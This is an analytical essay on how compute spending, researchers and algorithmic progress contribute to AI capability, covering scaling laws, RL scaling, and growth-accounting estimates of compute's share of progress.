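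An extra dollar for research mostly pays for more experiments. A team might test a new training method on a small model, compare the result with the old method, and repeat the test at larger sizes before risking an expensive final run. Much of the money goes to ideas that fail. A competitor that learns which ideas worked can skip many of these tests, so some of the first team's spending also helps its rivals.

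### Can researchers and compute replace each other?

Good researchers may need fewer experiments because they choose better ideas and learn more from small tests. A less selective team could try everything if it had enough compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds back research.

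Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI systems that did research could keep improving AI without more compute. They combine research compute K and labour L into a total research effort F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of compute. The table shows how F changes when a company adds researchers but keeps the same compute, with equal weights and everything starting at 1.

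| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | no limit |

With equal weights, the same numbers apply to a company that buys more compute but hires nobody. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited spending on chips can at most double its research effort.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically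 indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace such experiments at all.

The estimates differ because a single operation became cheaper while a frontier experiment became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls by 90% while the newest model needs 100 times as many operations, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Companies bought far more compute as operations became cheaper, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But if progress depends on frontier-sized experiments, they were spending a growing share of their budgets on something whose price was rising faster than wages, as one would expect if they had no good replacement for it.

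There is little reason for confidence in either estimate. The sample has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. They also lacked yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. This fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures suggest that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time.

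How far talented researchers can make up for limited compute probably depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If they predict it well, talented people can make progress with modest compute, but otherwise a company needs frontier-sized tests no matter how many people it employs.

Companies can now also use compute to do some of the labour. Claude made more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research work before 2025, so their data cannot show how this changes the balance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute for their experiments. A company could have thousands of AI researchers and still make slow progress because it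 lacked chips to test their ideas, or because people still had to do some of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a similar limit into its model by assuming that research tasks are complements, so it is not independent evidence that they are complements.

### Paying for researchers

Developers spend heavily on people as well as chips. When Meta made frontier AI a priority in late 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large pay packages and promised their new lab "industry-leading levels of compute", according to Epoch AI. The promise of compute suggests he expected researchers to care about their experiments as well as their salaries.

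Much of the pay comes in shares. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that, at the end of June, the company had yet to record a further $26.8 billion from existing awards as an expense. The $26.8 billion averages roughly $5 million per employee, based on Anthropic's headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September, but the awards also cover some outside workers and individual amounts vary widely. Anthropic does not disclose in its prospectus how much of this pay goes to researchers.

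Paying employees in shares leaves a company more cash for chips, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it. When investors value the company more highly, it can offer the same pay with fewer shares, which helps it hire even before it raises new money.

Hiring has grown more slowly than spending on compute. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, while its quarterly compute bill rose by 382%. Compute spending per employee therefore rose by nearly 80%, though higher prices account for some of that. Experienced researchers take years to train, so in the short run higher pay mostly changes which company they work for.

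## From computing power to capability

Epoch AI estimates that the compute for training frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Researchers can predict fairly well how much a given increase in compute will improve a model's predictions of text, but they are much worse at predicting what the improved model will be able to do.

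### What more training compute buys

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how a model's error falls as the model, its data or its compute grows. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

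L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. The error on one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess how a text continues.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
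- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text, with B and β playing the same roles.

More compute can shrink only the last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss. Training compute is estimated as C = 6ND, or six operations per parameter for each token. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in detail for six models and found this estimate accurate to within about 10%.

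A developer with a fixed amount of compute, C, has to choose between a larger model and more training text. The loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At that point, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1% more data. If the developer keeps this balance as C grows, the reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is C^(−0.154). Ten times the compute therefore leaves 10^(−0.154), or about 70%, of the reducible loss.

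In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in the original fit. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the predictions even worse. Compute is somewhat more productive under the new fit.

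| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Cut from 10× compute | Compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 30% | about 90× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 | 34% | about 50× |

The second fit is the better guide because it implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with the original team's two other methods, whereas the original fit implied about 70. It is still uncertain. Moving both exponents by one standard error changes the compute multiple needed to halve the reducible loss to anywhere between 40 and 61. If compute grows fivefold a year, compute alone would take about two and a half years to halve that loss.

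To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The table applies the second fit to Chinchilla and to larger runs that divide their extra compute equally between parameters and data.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.157 | 1.974 |
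| 10× | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100× | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000× | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold increase adds nine times Chinchilla's training compute and lowers the loss by 0.053. The second adds 90 times Chinchilla's compute and lowers the loss by 0.035, so each added unit of compute reduces the loss by about one-fifteenth as much as in the first step. Both reductions are small relative to the total loss. Chinchilla assigns the correct next token a probability of about 13.9% on (geometric) average, compared with 14.6% for the model with ten times the compute and 16.2% for a perfect predictor.

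Using compute well can matter as much as having more of it. An earlier model, Gopher, used about as much compute as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. According to the second fit, a run that balanced parameters and tokens well could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, explains that the 20-token rule minimises only the training loss for a given training budget, and that developers deliberately train small models for longer because they are cheaper to run. By the second fit, a model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but processing each token for users would take half as much. The developer would recover the extra training compute after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens, which would take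 less than three days at a billion 1,000-token answers a day.

Predictions become less reliable for models much larger than those used to fit the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula and compares it with Chinchilla's on several collections of training runs. On one collection, Chinchilla's formula had about three times as much error far outside the fitted range as inside it. The last row of the table above is therefore only a rough guide.

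### From lower loss to better answers

A small difference in loss can come with a large difference in accuracy. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Chinchilla's loss was about 4% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, so it made 19% fewer mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla's training data, which was four times as large as Gopher's, may have included more of the Wikipedia test text, so they put more weight on the exam results.

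Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. It was about as likely as Gopher to produce toxic text when given no prompt, so lower loss did not by itself reduce toxic output.

The mismatch arises partly because loss is an average over all text, while some important skills affect only a few tokens. Suppose arithmetic accounts for 0.5% of tokens, and a model's loss on them falls from 3 to 0.5 because it has learned to add. Its average loss falls by only 0.0125, less than a quarter of the fall from ten times the compute in the table. Slightly better guesses about common phrases could lower the average by the same amount, and few users would notice them.

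Test scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. They start near what guessing would produce, rise quickly over a narrow range, and level off once the model can answer nearly every question. The same reduction in loss can therefore add 20 percentage points in the middle of the curve and almost nothing at either end.

On long tasks, a small improvement in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the success rate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. For a 100-step task, the same improvement raises the success rate from 0.6% to 37%. A model that can notice and repair its errors would do better at either accuracy, and the gap between the two success rates would be smaller.

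### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Predicting text is now only the first stage of training, called pre-training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Developers can also use more compute at inference by letting the model write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first models built around this combination, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

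The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) compared the returns to inference compute and RL compute in *How Well Does RL Scale?* by measuring the slopes of OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. About 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this pattern, with scores rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

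A model learns much less per token from reinforcement learning (RL) than from pre-training. In pre-training, it learns from every token, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the amount at a few bits per token once training is well under way. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit. But a bit from RL can be more useful, because RL can reward a method that no human text contains.

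At first, developers could scale up RL without adding much to their total compute, because they started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, increasing RL tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought in October 2025 that the leading developers were approaching that point, and a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached it.

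Ord then estimates how much more compute it would take to match the jump between two generations of GPT models, each of which used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last. His estimate is 1,000 times more inference compute or a million times more RL compute. The RL figure is very rough because it assumes that RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference. If RL needed only one and a half times as many, the figure would be about 30,000 times. OpenAI had also removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the scale, and his best data come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

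Better data on RL are starting to appear. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study RL systematically, because it had no equivalent of the scaling laws that predict pre-training results. They fitted S-shaped curves, which level off at a ceiling. On such a curve, the gain from more RL depends on how close a model already is to its ceiling, so no single exchange rate between RL and other compute can hold everywhere.

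The developer pays for inference every time someone uses the model. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents and is right 20% of the time, while using 100 times more inference compute raises the cost to $10 and the success rate to 80%. The average cost of a correct answer then rises from 50 cents to $12.50, which is worth paying only for problems that matter enough. Longer reasoning also cannot fully replace training. Ord notes that some models level off below 80% however long they work, and a better-trained model may go further.

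These costs fall over time. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year as chips and methods improve. At that rate, the $10 answer would cost 10 cents again in a little over three years. But a developer that wants the best possible answers today still has to pay the full price, and so do its customers.

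### Can cheap models catch up?

If each increase in compute improves a model less than the last, a company that spends far more than its rivals might end up with only a slightly better model. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) formalizes this idea with two developers that each start with $1,000 for a training run. The "meek" developer always spends $1,000, while the leader multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. For both developers, chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year and better training methods make that computing 2.8 times as effective, so even the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year.

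Gundlach and colleagues use a scaling law in which total loss is 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155). With their numbers, the reducible loss of the two models changes as follows.

| Year | Leader's budget | Meek model | Leader's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
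| 15 | $195 billion | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader keeps increasing its budget. The leader has already removed most of the loss it can, while the meek developer still has a lot left to gain. With the smaller exponent from an earlier scaling law by OpenAI researchers, the peak comes after about ten years. For tasks with many steps, the leader keeps its advantage for longer.

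In the same model, however, the meek developer's delay keeps growing even as the gap in loss shrinks. It reaches the leader's year-5 performance in about year 9.7 and the leader's year-10 performance in about year 19.3. It also has less than three times as much reducible loss as the leader in year 5, but seven times as much in year 10. Whether it has caught up depends on what the remaining loss contains. If it is mostly obscure facts and turns of phrase, few users will care, but if it includes the rare skills needed for new research or for finding flaws in software, the leader still has a valuable advantage.

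The result also depends on everyone sharing improvements in training methods. A developer that kept its best methods secret would slow its rivals, and the gap could last much longer. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the model applies to RL and artificial training data, because these let a model learn things beyond the fixed body of human text. They add that a lead could remain valuable in adversarial settings, where small differences in ability can decide who wins.

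Gundlach and colleagues' evidence from real models is mixed. Models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved quickly towards the best score on a harder version of MMLU, which supports the idea for people who only want to use a good model. But a cheap model may owe its quality to the large budget of the developer that trained it. For training, they had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for compute, and they call the results inconclusive, though if anything the gap was constant or growing.

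### Rising costs and steady gains

Ord argues more broadly that the industry treats scaling laws as good news when they show very poor returns. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that halving the loss under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law takes about a million times more compute. This is much larger than the factors of 50 or 90 above because it applies to the whole loss, including the part that Hoffmann and colleagues treat as irreducible. By their formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss.

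How much AI seems to improve with more compute depends heavily on the measure used. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. For well-balanced training runs, an increase of that size would cut the reducible loss roughly in half on either fit. Users saw clear improvements in both generations, so halving the reducible loss seems very valuable, even if it takes far more compute. Ord agrees that the practical value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures do.

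A model's value can jump when its performance crosses a threshold. A company may have to check all of an AI agent's work if the agent fails one time in 20, but may let it work alone if it fails one time in 1,000. Crossing that threshold saves the company most of the checking, while an equally large improvement in a less reliable agent might save it nothing. This gives developers a reason to pay for small gains, but they don't know in advance where the thresholds are or how much compute they will need to reach them. Cheaper models will also cross the same thresholds later, so the leader is partly paying to get there sooner.

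The strongest evidence that progress has not yet slowed is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year over the same period. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning therefore probably account for much of the recent progress. However, developers have also put most of their effort into reasoning models, which would widen the difference.

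A linear rise in this index is compatible with diminishing returns. Training compute grew fivefold a year while the index rose by a constant amount, so each additional point took more compute than the last. If compute were the only cause, the index would gain about 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The true effect must be smaller, because training methods improved at the same time. The index also has no natural unit, and a rise of 14 points could mean a modest change in one kind of work and a large one in another. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in compute will produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

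Ord wrote in February, in Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), that developers still had room for perhaps two more tenfold increases in RL, and that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought scaling would become about half as important to progress as it had been since 2020. He also warned that benchmarks now give a more favorable picture than before. One reason is that RL works best on tasks that a program can check. The other is that a test that ignores cost can show progress even as each success becomes more expensive.

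The limited supply of chips may provide a better test of these views. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of compute. If growth in frontier training compute slowed from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the rate at which the chip supply is growing, compute's yearly contribution to capability would fall by 43%. A clear drop in the index's growth would support Ord's view. If the index kept rising by 14 points a year for another few years, that would suggest that better methods can make up for much of the missing compute.

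## How much of the progress spending explains

Frontier developers have trained their models with more compute and better methods at the same time, so measuring what the money achieved requires dividing the improvement between the two. Economists have the same problem with national economies, which grow through both extra machines and workers and better technology. They use a technique called growth accounting, in which they measure the inputs, calculate how much growth those should have produced, and attribute the rest to technology. AI researchers do this with training compute and call the rest algorithmic progress.

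### Dividing the growth

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If new methods cut that amount to a third, a developer's effective compute is three times its actual training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year.

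Because the two factors multiply, growth accounting takes their shares in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

compute's share = ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln 3) = 1.61 / 2.71 = 59%

A logarithmic scale also fits the evidence on capability, since each tenfold increase in compute has raised Epoch AI's index by roughly the same number of points.

Higher spending explains only part of the 59%, because computing also became cheaper. Training costs grew only 3.5-fold a year, so on the same assumptions, higher spending accounts for 46% of the growth (ln 3.5 divided by ln 15), cheaper computing for 13% and better methods for 41%.

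These shares depend heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows well. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives 6. Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, gave a best guess of 10 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), where he also tried to allow for the later stages of training. He put an 80% chance on the true rate lying between 2 and 50. He also listed a guess of 20 by another researcher, Aaron Scher, and a recalculation of the 2024 estimate with newer data, which gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64.

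| Algorithmic progress per year | Origin of the figure | Compute's share | Share of bigger training budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Bottom of the interval for the 2024 estimate | 80% | 62% |
| 3× | The 2024 estimate | 59% | 46% |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 47% | 37% |
| 10× | Anson Ho's best guess | 41% | 32% |
| 20× | Scher's guess | 35% | 27% |
| 64× | Top of the interval for the 2024 estimate | 28% | 22% |

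Based on one estimate's 95% interval, compute could account for anywhere from 28% to 80% of the growth. That is between 4 and 11 of the 14 points that Epoch AI's index has been gaining each year.

The last column also leaves out most of what developers spend on research. It counts only the rising cost of training runs, and final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Much of the rest went to experiments, whose discoveries appear in the table as better methods. Gains from better training data appear there too. Ho thinks they account for most of the measured progress in methods, and good data is expensive. He notes that Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have data-related costs in the billions. Spending has therefore probably contributed more than the last column suggests. Growth accounting cannot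 measure how much more, because developers get some better methods for free from published papers.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Researchers cannot follow progress for long on any single test, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Ho and colleagues put many tests on one scale by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the difficulty of the test, D:

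score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that test. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On the resulting scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's index uses the same approach with different units.

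They then split capability into two parts, C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is the return on compute and b is the quality of the methods. To measure k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. Only three model families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To make the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need to multiply its training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

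The answer changes a great deal with the family chosen. The last column below assumes that compute grows fivefold a year.

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Algorithmic progress per year | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 55% |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 49% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 33% |

A low k raises the estimate because it leaves more of the improvement unexplained and makes each unit of unexplained improvement equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it.

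*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, in which the compute needed for a given result halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. The similar figures do not confirm one another, because they are not three measurements of the same quantity. The second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the falling price of using open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

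The 2024 study's estimate may also be biased because it assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, a regression cannot easily separate their effects on model quality. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could distort the estimate in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true rate might be as much as nine times lower.

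Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but scores much higher on the MMLU exam. From this and similar comparisons within the GPT series, Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of two to five each year. That range would put compute's share of progress between 50% and 70%, though it covers only pre-training and a single exam.

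### Scale, shared methods and company secrets

A developer's methods may be common knowledge or its own secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

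Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. The period term captures methods that everyone adopted, the developer term captures a company's own advantage, and the remainder captures what is specific to one model.

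Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in score, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. These shares are very different for the best models. Mertens and colleagues compared the top scorer in the first part of their sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%), with the top scorer in the last part, GPT-4.5 (84.6%).

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
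|---|---|
| Compute, up about 5,000-fold | +2.9 |
| Shared progress in methods | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale. Shared methods improved 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of the sample, or around 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

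The estimate of 80% to 90% is probably too high. Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so a 5,000-fold increase in compute between them means growth of about 200-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figure is fivefold. Part of the problem is that the comparison starts with Llama 2, even though OpenAI had released the far more capable GPT-4 four months earlier.

The figure for GPT-4.5 is doubtful too. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate, which implies about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. In Epoch AI's most generous scenario, 100,000 chips ran for 165 days. Running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would have performed 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, about a third of the outside estimate.

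The study's separate results for large models also suggest that compute explains a smaller share of the progress. Among the 61 models from major developers with above-median compute, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, while shared progress adds 0.80. By these estimates, compute accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or roughly 70%, and shared methods account for most of the rest.

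Compute is still the largest factor, and it remained so when Mertens and colleagues removed all the models whose compute had been estimated by outsiders. They also left out ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. Including them made progress at the frontier depend less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

Methods matter far more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold during the period, from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Efficiency also varies widely between companies. Microsoft's models appear to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers.

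Some of that efficiency comes from larger models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models, and Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a bigger model and retraining it. This copying, called distillation, can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, using 3% of that model's training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, so the saving looks like the result of better methods.

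### Methods that pay off at scale

The accounting so far assumes that better methods multiply efficiency by the same factor in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the 2024 study's finding that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify which inventions were responsible.

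Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, and including the change from an older type of network, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual gains. Even with rough allowances for better data and other changes that they could not test, the researchers accounted for less than a factor of 100 at this scale.

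They attribute most of the missing gain to two changes that become more valuable as compute grows. The first is the move from LSTMs to Transformers, which were introduced in 2017. LSTMs read text one token at a time and carry a running summary, while Transformers can refer back to earlier tokens directly. The second is the correction of OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, which had led developers to build models that were too large for their training data.

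To measure the first change, they trained both kinds of network at several sizes, none larger than 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They calculated the effect of the second change from published scaling laws. Then they extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

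| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore make up 88% of the gain. But this is a very long extrapolation. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five powers of ten short of the 2023 figure. The result also depends heavily on the details. An earlier version, which extended the trend to 10²³ operations, put the total at more than 20,000. The two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25%. Their total remains 6.5 times smaller than the one they set out to explain, and they ran no experiments on training data or reinforcement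 learning.

If the finding holds at larger scales, growth accounting has no single right answer, because the result depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year, with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before. Compared with an LSTM, the developer's methods seem to become 63% more efficient each year, so growth accounting would credit them with 26% of the growth in effective compute, even though the developer has invented nothing. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the methods do not improve at all, and all the growth is credited to compute.

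The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of the problem. Capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute, so better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them.

| A | T | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 |

Doubling both compute and the quality of methods raises capability fourfold. If compute doubles first, capability doubles, and the better methods then double it again, so each gets half the credit. If the methods improve first, capability does not rise until compute doubles, so compute gets all the credit. The data cannot show which order is correct.

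This seems to strengthen the claim that capital drives progress, because a funding cut would also take away much of what looks like algorithmic progress. But according to the same appendix, researchers may have found methods that work at large scale because growing compute made such methods worth looking for and possible to test. Economists call this directed technical change. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. In that case, a freeze in spending would slow progress by less than the historical record implies.

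Neither side has much evidence. The appendix calls Gundlach and colleagues' result conclusive, which is too strong for an extrapolation from such small models. But the reply is a conjecture, because no leading developer has yet had to work for years with a fixed amount of compute.

### Companies that spent more and less

xAI, now SpaceXAI, is the best example of what money can do. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Two years later, its Grok 4 model scored 2.51 on Ho and colleagues' scale, level with OpenAI's o3 and 0.14 below GPT-5. The frontier usually advances that much in about three months. With a great deal of money for chips, xAI had almost caught up with companies that had been building language models for years. But it also hired experienced researchers and could read what others had published, so its rise is better evidence that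 money can bring a company close to the frontier than that money advances the frontier.

Epoch AI reports that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall 244-million-fold in a year. Ho uses this example to show that comparing a single pair of models reveals little about the rate of progress.

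The comparison within OpenAI is harder to dismiss, and it shows that a much better model does not always need a bigger training run. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's September 2025 newsletter (Epoch AI, 2025). Yet it scored 0.56 units higher, about a year's worth of progress, and came out only six months later.

However, GPT-5 was not necessarily cheap to develop or use. It is a reasoning model, and Ho and a co-author have estimated that the switch to reasoning models was worth about ten times more pre-training compute, but with much higher inference costs. OpenAI also paid for the experiments behind the new approach. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

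*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 because companies found approaches such as reinforcement learning, which improved models while using only a fraction of total training compute. It concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had believed. That is plausible, but Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* explains why the effects of ideas and spending are hard to separate. Within a few months, developers gave models more compute at inference, used more reinforcement learning and trained them to write out their reasoning. Some of these changes were ideas and others were mainly expenses.

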